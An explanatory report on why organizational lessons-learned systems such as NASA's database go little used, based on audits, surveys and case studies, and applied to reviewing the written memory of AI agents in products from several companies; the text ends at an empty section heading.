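# Why institutional lessons-learned systems fail, and what that means for reviewing the memory of AI agents

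## What a lessons-learned system is, and how AI agents came to write lessons

A lessons-learned system is the set of people, rules and databases an organization uses to try to pass on what its staff have learned from experience. Someone who has been through a failure or an unexpected success writes down what others should do next time. Someone else checks the text, a database stores it, and a colleague facing a similar job should then find it and act on it. Organizations have run such systems since the late 1980s. NASA, the US Army, the US Navy, the Department of Energy and many private firms have them.

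AI agents now do something similar. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some agents write notes about their past runs and read them before later ones, and some of the companies that sell agents let a person review the notes first. Agents have done this for only a few years, so it is hard to tell from them alone how much a reviewer can expect to catch. Organizations have collected and checked lessons for decades and have documented the results at length.

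The word "lesson" has a strict meaning and a loose one. *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap*, a 2001 conference paper by Aha, Weber and colleagues, defines a lesson as a validated distillation of someone's experience that could significantly improve a process if others in the organization reused it. "Validated" here means factually and technically correct, so a lesson cannot be false under this definition. In the loose sense, a lesson is a statement, drawn from past experience, about what to do or avoid in a later situation. It may be wrong or useless, so this meaning is better suited to asking how many entries in a database are good. *Two decades of design research on lessons-learned systems* (Hou and El-Gayar, 2024) notes that a lesson does not describe a complete process and that it can record a success as well as a failure.

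Aha and Weber's group say a reusable lesson needs four things: the task it concerns, the conditions under which it applies, a suggestion, and an explanation of how somebody came to learn it. One lesson they took from the Navy's database advises adding a third to the inventory of medical supplies for evacuating civilians if the climate is tropical. The "if" clause is the lesson's scope condition, which tells a reader when the advice applies. Without it, planners would also add a third to the supplies for an evacuation from Norway.

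Lessons are stored in a repository, which is usually a searchable database for staff and a folder of text files for an agent. The Navy's active, unclassified repository held 5,120 lessons in November 2000. Organizations record lessons mostly because people leave. When an engineer retires or moves to another project, the organization loses whatever knowledge was never written down.

### One lesson through the five steps

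Writers on the subject divide the work into five steps: collect, verify, store, distribute and reuse. An invented case shows what each involves.

At a water company's pumping station, a thin water-filled pipe called the sensing line connects the main to a pressure gauge in an outdoor box. One January night, the water in the line freezes and traps the pressure at the gauge. The main empties, but the gauge still shows 4 bar, so the control system keeps the pump running without water until its seal fails.

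The company *collects* a lesson when the shift engineer fills in a form the next morning: "Gauge gave false reading, pump seal destroyed. Protect instruments from cold." The entry is true but would not help anyone much.

To *verify* it, an instrument specialist pulls the temperature log and the pressure trace. The trace is flat for six hours, although pressure in a live main always varies. The gauge works normally on the bench, so the fault was in the line. The specialist rewrites the entry to read, "Where a water-filled sensing line runs outdoors and the air can drop below freezing, fit a heating cable, and before start-up open the vent to check that the reading moves." This version has a scope condition and an action that somebody can carry out.

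A records clerk *stores* the entry with a title, an equipment type and some keywords. If the clerk files the entry under "pump seals", a designer who searches for "pressure gauges" will miss it.

The company can *distribute* the lesson by leaving the entry in the database for people to look up, mailing it to every site, or writing the advice into its design standard. With the last option, people can follow the advice without knowing about the lesson. Teams of lesson analysts and doctrine experts at the Center for Army Lessons Learned similarly work lessons into the Army's official procedures. Some lessons don't fit a standard, though, because they are true exceptions to the rule. Aha and Weber's group favoured planning software that shows the lesson when the user reaches the decision it concerns.

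*Reuse* happens two years later, when a designer at another site reads the entry and adds a heating cable to a drawing. Until then, the lesson has taken several people's time and changed nothing.

In the systems that Aha and Weber's group surveyed around 2000, software supported only part of this chain. Organizations had electronic forms for collecting lessons and search tools for distributing them. They typically built nothing to support verification or reuse and left both to whoever had time.

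### How an agent writes a lesson

By default, an agent starts each session with no record of the last one. If it spent an hour yesterday finding out that a certain test fails unless a database is running, it will spend another hour finding that out today. Agent memory addresses this problem. It is text that an agent saves in one session and that software shows it, or lets it look up, in later ones.

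The term "agent memory" leaves out some things that people also call learning. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 of an article by the AI company Anthropic, lists three: retraining, which changes the model's numerical weights; whatever the model picks up within a single conversation; and the summary it makes of a long conversation so that it can keep working.

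A lesson enters agent memory roughly as follows. Each run leaves a run record, the full log of what the agent did and saw. Research papers call this a trajectory, and product manuals call it a transcript. A coding agent's record would include every command it typed, every error message it received and the final test results. A model reads the record and a verdict on how the run went, then writes a short rule. Software adds the rule to the agent's starting text before a later run, or the agent looks it up.

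*Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) describes one version in symbols. In its notation, *z* is a task, *x* is the model's answer, *f* is feedback, and *M* is the memory, a set of text files. The sign ~ means "drawn from", and *p* is the range of texts a model may produce given what comes after the bar.

1. The model answers a task: *x* ~ *p*(*x* | *z*).
2. A second model grades the answer against a scoring guide *R* that the first model does not see: *f* ~ *p*eval(*f* | *x*, *R*).
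3. The first model reads the feedback and updates its files: *M′* ~ *p*(*M′* | *M*, *f*, *x*).
4. On a later task *z′*, it lists the file names, opens those that look relevant, and answers: *x′* ~ *p*(*x′* | *z′*, *M′*).

The answering model is the same in the first line and the last; only *M* has changed. Because *M* is plain text that a person can open, correct or delete, people can review an agent's memory in a way they can't review a model's weights.

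In the third line, a particular event becomes a general rule. In Gallego's example, the grader criticizes the second paragraph of a text for lacking synesthetic language, meaning description that mixes the senses. The model turns this into a "key principle" of favoring colors that sound and sounds that taste. The principle isn't limited to any kind of text, so any limit has to come from the name of the file it is in. Gallego's instructions encourage this by telling the model that "the aim is generalization, not focusing on concrete examples".

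Earlier methods differ mainly in what the model reads and what it writes. Reflexion, from 2023, had a model write a short reflection after a failed attempt and read it before trying the same task again. ExpeL, from the same year, compared failed and successful attempts across many training tasks and drew general advice for new tasks. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, extracted routines that recurred in past runs, such as the steps for searching a shopping site. ReasoningBank, from 2025, wrote strategy notes from both successes and failures, with a model judging whether each attempt had succeeded. Unlike Reflexion, the later methods apply their notes to new tasks, where a note that omits the conditions under which it applies can do harm.

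The field has since grown quickly. In *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 218 papers published from 2023 to 2025, with a steep rise in 2025. They describe researchers training models to manage their own memory, where earlier systems followed hand-written rules. They also describe agents that package what they have learned as "skills", files that other agents can load. A lesson can now reach agents that had no part in the run that prompted it. Bronsdon (2026) reports in *The State of Agent Memory* that a mid-2026 survey of 435 papers on always-on agents found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors in it or discarding it.

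Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that an agent that takes notes while it works has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. One answer, also developed in 2026, is to write or revise the notes between sessions, when a model can go through many run records together. Anthropic calls this "dreaming".

All five institutional steps have a counterpart in AI agent memory, and a model can carry out most of them unattended. The record of the agent's run replaces the engineer's form, and software stores the lessons and handles much of their distribution. Verification is the step a designer can leave out without stopping the system.

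### What current products let a person review

The makers of agents disagree about when a person should see a lesson. In some products, a lesson takes effect only after someone approves it. Google's Auto Memory, as documented in May 2026, is an experimental feature of Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, and is off by default. A background agent reads past sessions that have at least ten user messages and have been idle for at least three hours, then drafts memory updates or reusable procedures. The drafts wait in an inbox where the user can read, apply or discard each one. Google acknowledges that the quality of the drafts depends on the model's ability to tell durable patterns from one-off incidents.

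LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, requires human approval of memory updates by default. The agent pauses at each update until a person accepts, edits or rejects it, according to a June 2026 version of LangChain's *Manage agent settings*. The company advises customers to turn this off for agents that run on a schedule, since they would otherwise wait indefinitely. The advice is sensible, but following it removes human review from the agents that people are least likely to be watching.

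Anthropic's agents can change memory at two points, under different rules. One is during work, when an agent writes notes into a memory store, a collection of text documents it sees as a folder. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, current in November 2026, describes write access as the default, with no approval step before a note takes effect, so review comes afterwards. Every change adds a new version of the note to a log, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says developers can trace a note to the agent and session it came from. To undo a change, a developer fetches the old version and writes its text back into the note. Old versions may disappear after 30 days, although recent versions of a note still in use stay longer.

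Agents can also write lessons through "dreaming", a feature Anthropic announced at a developer conference in May 2026. The company presented it as a way for agents to spot recurring mistakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream'* (2026). A dream is a background job that reads an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions. It produces a second store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. According to Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers could choose automatic updates or review changes before they took effect.

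As of November the feature was still a research preview, and its manual, Anthropic's *Dreams*, describes no automatic setting. The job leaves the old store untouched and produces a new one, which the developer inspects and then either attaches to future sessions or discards. This inspection is a safeguard if someone does it, but a developer's own program could attach the new store as soon as the job ends. Careful review is also harder here than with Google's inbox, because the job delivers a whole reorganized store, which can hold up to 10,000 notes.

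OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, gives users a smaller role. According to OpenAI's *Memories*, as of May 2026, the agent's memory feature is off by default and, once turned on, writes its files in the background. Users can open the files, but OpenAI describes no approval step and advises against relying on manual edits as the main way to control the feature. For rules that must always apply, it recommends that teams use their ordinary project documentation.

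GitHub relies partly on an automatic check of what its coding assistant, Copilot, remembers. Copilot stores facts about a software project along with citations to the code that supports them. Before using a fact, it compares the citations with the current code and drops the fact if they no longer hold. As of June 2026, Copilot also deleted unused entries after 28 days, and project owners could read and delete the rest. GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) reports that the prompt asking permission to save a memory now states whether it will reach one user or everyone on the project. The citation check suits facts about code, but it is less clear what line of code could support advice such as "try the smaller fix first".

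### Four ways a lesson can fail

The pumping-station lesson can go wrong in four ways, and each has an equivalent in agent memory.

Low retrieval means that the repository contains the right lesson, but nobody reads it when it would help. The designer never searches, or searches for the wrong word. An agent that chooses files by their names can miss the one it needs. When software inserts every note automatically, this failure mostly goes away, but the model has more text to read.

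A lesson is poor quality if it is false or gives the reader nothing to act on. "Protect instruments from cold" is an example of a lesson with nothing to act on. An AI agent might similarly write "check the configuration carefully".

Misgeneralization is applying a lesson to situations it does not fit, or drawing a rule that the experience does not support. Suppose a designer reads about the heating cable and fits one to a sensing line full of liquid propane. The heat boils the propane and the gauge misreads again, this time because of the lesson. An agent also misgeneralizes if it fails to download one file during an outage and then notes that the website is unusable. Such a note can be hard to spot in review because the event behind it happened and the sentence reads well.

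Review fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as the number of items to approve grows. The instrument specialist spent a whole morning on one entry, with the temperature log open. If forty entries had been due by Friday, the specialist might well have approved the shift engineer's first version. Agents add to the number of entries to review, since a company can run hundreds of them at once and each finished run can produce a new draft.

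## Audits and staff surveys of lesson repositories

The best-documented repository is NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, which began on paper in 1992 and became an online database in 1994. Government auditors surveyed its intended users in 2001 and again about ten years later, and both times found that many of them did not use it.

### The 2001 survey and the 2002 report

In late 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars within about ten weeks. Mars Climate Orbiter burned up because its navigation software mixed English and metric units. Mars Polar Lander disappeared during its descent, most likely because its engines shut down too early. A House subcommittee then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether NASA was applying the lessons of earlier failures. NASA's rules already required managers to consult its lessons-learned database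 before major milestones and to submit any significant lessons.

GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) was based on an online questionnaire sent to all 192 of NASA's program and project managers, who together oversaw about 240 programs and projects. Of these, 115 (60 percent) replied. Among those who replied, 27 percent had not heard of NASA's lessons database before the survey, 23 percent had submitted a lesson in the previous two years, and 17.5 percent, about 20 people, had applied a lesson they found there.

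In total, 45 percent of managers said their project had searched the database at least once in two years, 22 percent said it had not, and 29 percent did not know. Even if every manager who remembered applying a lesson from the database was on a project that had searched it, most managers whose projects searched did not remember applying any. Managers said they learned lessons mainly from engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues.

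GAO believed its survey results held for all NASA managers, partly because the respondents' mix of fields roughly matched the agency's. But managers who had never heard of the database had less reason to finish a questionnaire about it, so real use may have been lower than the survey found.

GAO's *NASA* (2002) combined a survey of managers with site visits and interviews. The database held more than 900 lessons by then, and nobody checked whether lessons were still current after they were entered. One project official said going through them took about two weeks. Fifty-eight percent of the surveyed managers said NASA's systems did not let them find the right lesson at the right time, and 53 percent had found lessons useful less than a quarter of the time. Some were reluctant to write up their own mistakes for fear of looking like bad managers.

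GAO recommended that NASA:

1. write a plan setting out how lessons fit into its wider handling of knowledge;
2. put one manager in charge of all its work on lessons;
3. connect the separate lesson systems that centers and programs had built for themselves;
4. expand mentoring and storytelling;
5. reward staff for sharing lessons, for instance through performance reviews;
6. improve the database with easier search, more lessons from successes and a way to send out important ones;
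7. measure whether its work on lessons was effective.

NASA broadly agreed. The last item addressed a basic gap in tracking. The office that ran the database counted visits and searches but did not record whether anyone had applied a lesson.

*Lessons Learned and Knowledge Sharing* (Henderson, 2008) quotes the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. People who knew NASA's lessons database had told the board that design engineers and safety staff consulted it only on an ad hoc basis. Henderson, who managed NASA's lessons program, also reproduces a 2005 law in which Congress told NASA to reward sharing lessons and to penalize projects that could not show they had used them.

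### The Inspector General's audit of 2012

NASA soon loosened its rules. The 2002 and 2005 versions required managers to contribute lessons throughout a project. From 2007, managers had to contribute them only when the project closed, and the rules no longer explicitly required anyone to use the database. A space project can last many years and have several managers, so the person who closes it may not know what went wrong at the start.

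The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) describes this change and what managers did in practice. The auditors approached all 32 flight projects NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011, and 28 project managers answered. Sixteen had used the database during their project and 12 had not. Of the 16, six called it useful and ten said it had not helped. Of the 28, twelve had contributed lessons and ten knew of the rule that required them to. Some of those ten admitted that they had not complied.

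One manager reported finding nothing useful, "but we were able to say that we had checked this box". A search like that counts as use in the statistics, so even the figure of 16 probably overstates how many managers were looking for help.

Managers who hadn't contributed to the database gave different reasons. One said the team had applied its lessons directly to the next satellite in its series. Another said the team had built one-of-a-kind hardware and described the work in technical reports. A count of database entries would miss the lessons these two teams used or recorded elsewhere. A third manager said that nobody pays for writing lessons on projects already short of time and money, and that NASA disbands the team soon after launch.

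The figures are higher than those of 2001, but the two surveys covered different periods. Fifty-seven percent of managers had used the database, compared with 45 percent in 2001 whose projects had searched it, and 43 percent had contributed to it, compared with 23 percent. The earlier survey asked all managers about the previous two years, while the later one asked about whole projects that had reached launch. Eleven of the 28 managers in the later survey worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA and which had its own lessons process. The auditors note that JPL's managers concentrated on their laboratory's procedure, which makes it harder to interpret the finding that only ten managers knew the agency's rule.

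The auditors also counted the lessons each center had added to the database and listed what headquarters paid each center for the work. The last column below totals three years of those payments.

| Center | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | Total | Headquarters funding, fiscal 2008–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 34 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 | $115,000 |
| Dryden | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | $84,000 |
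| Glenn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 | $470,000 |
| Goddard | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | $75,000 |
| Headquarters | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | – |
| JPL | 14 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 71 | $70,000 |
| Johnson | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | $152,000 |
| Kennedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80 | 85 | $500,000 |
| Langley | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | $87,000 |
| Marshall | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 15 | $52,000 |
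| Stennis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | $85,000 |
| All | 87 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 23 | 94 | 265 | $1,691,000 |

Kennedy Space Center's 80 lessons in 2010 are weak evidence of a revival, because 78 of them concerned the Space Shuttle, which NASA retired the following year. From 2006 to 2009, JPL supplied 47 of the 84 new lessons. Several centers went years without adding a lesson.

The system cost $782,000 in fiscal 2011. At eight of the ten centers, the money covered only a fraction of one full-time employee. The auditors found little connection between funding and output. From 2008 to 2010, Glenn received almost seven times as much money as JPL but contributed 5 lessons, compared with JPL's 35. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Glenn, since part of its money paid for activities that served the whole agency.

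NASA's process for checking lessons was thorough on paper. A committee at the center validated each lesson, with help from a subject expert if necessary, and wrote a recommendation. The center's data manager then obtained clearance on export control, patents, legal questions and public affairs. A manager at headquarters reviewed the result, and a curator did a final quality check before uploading it.

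In practice, four of the ten centers had no committee, and a fifth had one but did not use it to develop lessons for headquarters. Six centers had not linked lessons to their engineering standards, so an engineer who followed a standard had no pointer to the experience behind it. Headquarters had assessed the process across the agency only once since 2005, and did not cover whether the committees were running it. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives no figures on how many lessons reviewers corrected or rejected. Its audit therefore shows that review lapsed at many centers, but not how good it was at the others.

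### Why the Jet Propulsion Laboratory kept contributing

The auditors do not explain JPL's record, but their figures suggest that neither following the rules nor extra money is enough to explain it. Glenn, the only other center that fully complied, contributed six lessons in six years. JPL added funds of its own, in amounts the auditors do not state, so its lessons cost more than the table suggests. Dryden also added its own funds but contributed only one lesson after 2005.

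A likelier explanation is that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) collected lessons mainly for itself. It had a written procedure by 1984, eight years before NASA's system existed even on paper. JPL's *Spacecraft Lessons Learned Reporting System* (1995) describes the process. Staff drew possible lessons from the failure reports and alerts that the laboratory already produced, so they did not have to wait for busy managers to volunteer them. They kept incidents that had seriously affected a mission, or could have ended one, if the experience might matter to other projects. A steering group with a member from every technical division supported the work. Staff sent finished lessons to the engineers and managers concerned and deleted entries that no longer applied, whereas NASA's agency-wide database kept its entries indefinitely.

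JPL also matched lessons to its own numbered provisions for flight projects, as a table in Henderson shows. One lesson came from the Mars Exploration Rovers, which returned more or less data through their relay link than predicted, disrupting the daily planning of drives and observations. JPL matched it to provision 6.2.4, which covers how projects predict the performance of such links.

JPL also read lessons from other NASA centers. In an August 2007 email, David Oberhettinger, JPL's representative in NASA's lessons program, reported adding one lesson from Kennedy and one from Johnson to the table and sending each to JPL's expert on the subject. Project managers at JPL could therefore benefit from the database without opening it themselves.

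NASA's *Schedule a Lessons Learned Debriefing at Each Major Project Milestone* (2010) records that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had begun asking flight projects for a lessons briefing before major milestones, while memories were fresh. NASA's rules at the time required lessons only at the end of a project.

Part of the difference may be that JPL had more missions to learn from, since 11 of the 28 managers were from JPL. The auditors also did not break down use of the database by center. JPL's record shows that an organization can keep its staff producing lessons for years with modest funds, but not that those lessons improved its project managers' decisions.

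### What NASA did with the database afterwards

NASA had done part of what GAO recommended in 2002. It improved the search function and accepted lessons in more formats, but it never finalized its draft plan for managing knowledge. In 2009 the Chief Engineer and the safety chief wrote to all centers, urging teams to hold a lessons-learned workshop as soon as they finished a major piece of work. The Chief Engineer later acknowledged that the letter had produced no measurable improvement.

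The NASA Office of Inspector General doubted that the system was worth about $750,000 a year, and asked the Chief Engineer to decide whether to keep it. The Chief Engineer replied that the benefits were hard to quantify but that monthly usage figures justified the cost. The auditors remained skeptical and left that recommendation open. NASA also promised to appoint a Chief Knowledge Officer and to have an agency-wide strategy by March 2013.

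Ten years after GAO asked for objective measures of effectiveness, the two sides were basing their arguments on a count of visits and a survey of 28 people, and neither side could say how often a lesson had changed a decision.

NASA has kept the database, and as of September 2026 its *Lessons Learned* page still describes it as the agency's main way of collecting and sharing lessons from programs and projects. NASA now also uses courses, articles, discussion groups, and updates to checklists and handbooks. The page gives no figures on how many projects consult the database. An undated NASA description mentions automatic notices to users who have registered an interest in a topic, and thousands of visitors a month. But the public can also search the database, and the visitors include people in education and manufacturing, so the visitor count is weak evidence of how much NASA's own engineers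 use it.

### Evidence from other organizations

For its 2002 report, GAO also looked at organizations with a good reputation for sharing knowledge. The World Bank spent about 3 percent of its administrative budget on knowledge sharing and had around 120 groups of staff with a common interest, such as services in city slums. The Department of Energy sent users email alerts about important lessons.

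Ford's managers had reason to read its database because the company expected every plant to raise productivity by 5 percent a year, and the database suggested ways to do it that Ford's experts had checked. NASA's managers already had tight schedules, and consulting the agency's database was an additional duty.

However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, because GAO chose organizations that others had praised and did not survey their staff as it had surveyed NASA's. It relied instead on interviews with key managers, company documents and published case studies. NASA might also have looked better if GAO had spoken only to the people running its knowledge projects.

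Complaints like those at NASA turn up in other fields. *Considerations for Implementing an Organizational Lessons Learned Process* (Fosshage, 2013) is a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on US national security. It cites a 2004 paper on aviation accident investigation that describes reuse of lessons as unplanned, by people who lack the time to search and often don't know what to search for. At the Department of Energy, which GAO had held up as a good example, two people setting up a lessons process found that staff associated lessons with mistakes and that managers took little direct ownership of the systems. However, the review also counts the GAO and Inspector General reports among its evidence that current practices fail, so it is only partly independent of the NASA case.

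*How do organisations learn from projects?* (Williams, 2006) reports a larger survey, with 522 usable responses from project managers in information technology, manufacturing, finance and other industries. The Project Management Institute, a professional association, sponsored the research. Of the respondents, 62.4 percent said their organization had formal procedures for learning from projects, but only 11.7 percent of that group, or about 7 percent of all respondents, said people followed them closely.

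Respondents also thought that lessons were less likely to reach people farther from their source. About 48 percent believed that lessons passed from an individual to the project team, 36 percent that they reached other project teams, and 22 percent that they reached elsewhere in the organization. Managers were much more likely to say that they had become more competent than to say that the organization had, or that its projects had become more successful.

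When asked what held their organizations back, 67 percent of respondents named lack of time and 62.5 percent named lack of management support. Only 21 percent said the repository was too hard to search, so better search alone would probably not have solved the problem. Still, half of those who suggested ways to make lessons easier to reach wanted a database or something similar, or assumed there would be one.

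Formal procedures seemed to help only where project management was already well established. Less developed organizations that had and followed them saw no significant benefit, which may be relevant to Glenn, since it complied fully but produced little. Organizations that gathered lessons at milestones or regular intervals also rated themselves higher on most measures of success. This supports the auditors' criticism of NASA for requiring lessons only at closeout, but the same people reported both the practice and its success.

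These respondents were unusually interested in the subject. Ninety-six percent belonged to the Project Management Institute, and many presumably found the survey through an emailed circular. One such email had 15 links, and the link to the survey was labeled with a question about whether organizations learn from projects. Williams acknowledges that the respondents are unlikely to represent project managers in general. Close adherence to procedures is probably even rarer among managers who would not have clicked on such a link.

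### Does low use mean low value?

All these surveys depend on what people remembered and were willing to admit. People asked by an auditor whether they follow a rule have a reason to exaggerate their compliance. Others may not know the answer. A 2008 table in Henderson links lessons to Kennedy's engineering standards, but the Inspector General's auditors surveyed the centers a few years later and recorded no such links at Kennedy. Either the practice had lapsed or the two sources meant different things by it.

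The samples are also small. The 28 managers in the 2012 audit ran nearly all of the flight projects launched in the period, so the audit is a good guide to those projects but a much weaker one to other work at NASA, let alone to hospitals or banks.

More importantly, nobody compared the results of projects that used lessons with those of projects that did not. A 2000 study by the research institute RAND, cited by GAO, identified NASA's failure to apply past lessons as a significant source of error. But individual cases are hard to interpret. NASA had learned from the failure of its 1992 Mars Observer mission that a spacecraft should transmit data on its condition during critical events, but the designers of Mars Polar Lander omitted these transmissions for the descent. The data would have given engineers a much better idea of why the lander was lost, but would not have kept its engines running.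 Following the lesson would therefore probably have helped later missions but not this one.

Low use of the database might have been reasonable, since 10 of the 16 managers who used it got no help from it. If reading the entries takes two weeks and usually doesn't help, a manager with a launch date to meet may be right to skip it.

A repository can be worth its cost even if most searches fail. Mars Polar Lander cost $113 million to develop, about 145 times what NASA spent on the lessons system in fiscal 2011. Preventing one such loss in a century would pay for the system, but a survey of 28 managers would almost certainly miss a benefit that rare. To detect it, NASA would have had to record which lessons changed a design or procedure and what happened next.

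The evidence that NASA's managers seldom found help in the database is much stronger than the evidence about how much this harmed the agency. The surveys also don't show whether people failed to find good lessons or sensibly ignored bad ones, which can't be determined without reading the entries.

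## Case studies of how lessons are written and why readers cannot use them

Researchers have looked at some of the entries in lessons-learned repositories at a handful of organizations other than NASA, and talked to the people who wrote and searched for them. These studies are small, but they explain better than the surveys why people who want help from a repository often fail to get it.

### Four organizations and their unread lessons

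For *Unpacking ‘lessons learned’*, Wiewiora and Murphy (2015) interviewed 39 people, mostly project managers, at four organizations: an engineering and building firm, a telecommunications company, a provider of communication services to government agencies, and a developer of mining technology. The first three required staff to write up lessons at the end of each project, but their managers seldom searched what colleagues had written.

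Some of their complaints were about visibility, meaning how easily people could get at the lessons. The engineering firm kept each project's lessons in that project's own folder, so a reader had to know which earlier project to look in. The telecommunications company scattered its lessons across a shared drive, several databases and a wiki. The government-services provider kept its lessons together in a spreadsheet, but staff found its more than 120 rows impossible to deal with. Someone could read 120 short entries in an hour, so length was probably only part of the trouble. Readers may also have had no quick way to tell which rows mattered to them.

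Other complaints were about process. The engineering firm's spreadsheet had a column for the action taken on each lesson, and staff had acted on only a few. Managers at the government-services provider never heard what became of the improvements they suggested, so they came to write lessons only because the rules required it. Delay also made them forget small details, which often include the conditions under which a piece of advice holds. One manager there explained that an end-of-project report might wait two or three months, by which time "you really can only remember the big things".

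Staff at the engineering firm said that every lessons document had a different format and different questions. Managers at two of the other organizations said that lessons stayed at a high level. Wiewiora and Murphy write that organizations often record lessons as "simple, line-item statements devoid of context", but they take this point from a 2008 conference paper by Purdon, and their own four cases support it only indirectly. They looked through some of the engineering firm's files but did not grade the quality of entries at any of the organizations. They also do not say how they chose the four organizations.

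The paper's proposed remedy, a wiki that anyone can edit, is supported mostly by interviewees' hopes for it. The mining firm's wiki was popular, but staff mainly used it to share knowledge within a project, which leaves unsolved the problem of getting lessons to the next project. The paper also cites an earlier trial in which a workplace wiki started well but had almost no users a year later. Staff who had worked there for more than two years felt it had little to offer them.

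A small, new repository can also contain bland entries. *Case Study in Practice*, a chapter in a book on post-project reviews, describes a small UK government body that had recently started a database of lessons from its end-of-project reports. People there already found the content "somewhat anodyne".

### What a usable lesson needs

The most detailed study of how organizations produce lessons is a doctoral thesis. Buttler (2016), in *Collecting lessons learned*, examined five multinational organizations, most of them in oil and gas, and followed eight separate efforts to collect lessons at three of them. Earlier research and interviews with seven people at four of the organizations yielded four criteria for a lesson that others can use:

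1. It is understandable, with enough context and a consistent format.
2. It has the right level of detail for its reader.
3. It describes the problem well enough for the reader to recognize it.
4. It offers a solution that the reader can carry out.

A project portfolio manager at an oil company described a lesson that seems to have met all four. The lesson covered a contractor's bad behavior on one project, its likely causes, some early signs of it and an idea for stopping it. A later project team watched for those signs, saw them and used the idea, and the manager said that this prevented a repeat. The manager had also seen lessons that were only "motherhood statements", which gave a desirable goal without suggesting how to reach it.

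How much a lesson has to contain depends on who will use it and when. One lesson from a refinery project concerned faults in the document that sets out a project's assumptions, which the company writes before the project team starts work. Head office could change how staff write the document, but a project manager who reads the lesson can only question the finished version. Buttler found that a lesson aimed at the wrong level can frustrate its reader even if it is true.

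Timing causes a similar mismatch. Earlier research by Newell and colleagues, which Buttler cites, found that project staff usually opened a lessons database after hitting a problem they could not solve. But the lessons in Buttler's cases were nearly all about prevention, so a reader whose project is already in trouble would mostly learn what the team should have done earlier.

### A one-line entry, rewritten

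APMG International, a company that certifies project managers, published some entries from real lessons logs. One of them reads, in full, "Proper analysis before scoping project solution". As the company points out, a reader can't even tell whether the team did this and it worked, or failed to do it and paid for it. A stranger to the project would also want to know:

- *Conditions:* What sort of project was it, and would the advice hold for a different sort?
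- *Action:* What did the team analyze, or fail to analyze, and how much analysis counts as "proper"?
- *Cause:* What went wrong, and why does the writer blame the analysis?
- *Evidence:* Which document or measurement supports this?
- *Contact:* Who was there and could answer questions?

A useful version could look like this. All the details are invented, since the original gives none.

> Before choosing software that staff will use away from the office, measure the mobile signal at a sample of sites. For the 2023 repair-scheduling project, we interviewed office managers but visited no sites, and chose a system that needs a constant connection. Crews had no signal at 31 of our 90 sites and could not close jobs there. Adding an offline mode cost £140,000 and delayed the launch by eight weeks. We have not yet tried this advice on another project. It does not apply to software that already works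 offline. Evidence: signal survey of 4 May 2023; change order 17. Contact: R. Osei, field operations.

A reviewer can now find mistakes in the lesson by checking the cost against the change order and the 31 sites against the survey. The cause is harder to check. Perhaps crews could not close jobs because the login page kept timing out, in which case measuring the signal would not have helped. The reviewer could look at sites with a good signal. If crews there closed their jobs normally, the writer's explanation is probably right. For a lesson written by an AI agent, a link to the run record would serve the same purpose as the change order.

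The original entry contains nothing to look up. Nobody could show it to be false, so a reviewer asked only whether it is correct will probably approve it.

The longer version takes more time to read and check. A spreadsheet with 120 entries of this length would contain more than 12,000 words and take about an hour to read, and checking every entry against its evidence would take days. People can also draw the wrong rule from sound evidence.

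### Why writers leave so much out

Buttler lists 20 obstacles to collecting good lessons. Half concern the people taking part, and the rest concern the organization, the time and purpose of the exercise, and the tools. The list draws on earlier research and on interviews at a construction company and a food manufacturer, both chosen because their lessons-learned systems had worked for years.

Even the construction company struggled to make people care. It required everyone to attend a lessons session, and projects complied, but a vice president said some did so only "to check the box", much as one of NASA's managers had. Some participants used the sessions to complain or to blame others. Reviewers often concluded that the team should simply have followed a standard the company already had, so the entry added nothing new.

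Participants struggled less with writing than with the thinking that has to come first: separating facts from opinions, deciding which details matter and working out what caused what. A knowledge manager at the company said that "putting it into the right words is not so difficult". A 1999 study by Busby, which Buttler summarizes, analyzed transcripts of four project reviews and found that participants tended to discuss a practice without comparing it with their experience on earlier projects. Without that comparison, it is hard to say under what conditions the practice works, so the scope condition may already be missing when someone writes the lesson.

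Lessons from success were rare. Two workshops on a large offshore project produced nine lessons in total, all negative. Engineers at the same company wrote 14 lessons in a new repository; 13 were negative and one was unclassified. In one of the company's departments, one workshop produced one positive lesson and nine negative ones, and another produced one positive and ten negative.

Part of this was due to framing. In one department workshop, participants noted that some engineers started a certain step of their analysis earlier than others, which everyone considered good. They recorded this as a problem of inconsistency rather than a success to copy, and suggested checklists for the less experienced engineers. At the food manufacturer, by contrast, staff mostly offered successes. Its knowledge manager attributed this to the industry's culture, but the company also called its entries "good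 practices", which may have influenced what people sent in.

The shortage of positive lessons matters because negative lessons usually recommend something the team did not do. At least six of the nine lessons from the offshore project made this kind of recommendation. The record of a failed project can show that the failure happened, but not that the proposed remedy would have prevented it. Buttler therefore describes such lessons as beliefs about what might work, which need testing before anyone treats them as knowledge.

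### A repository compared with workshops

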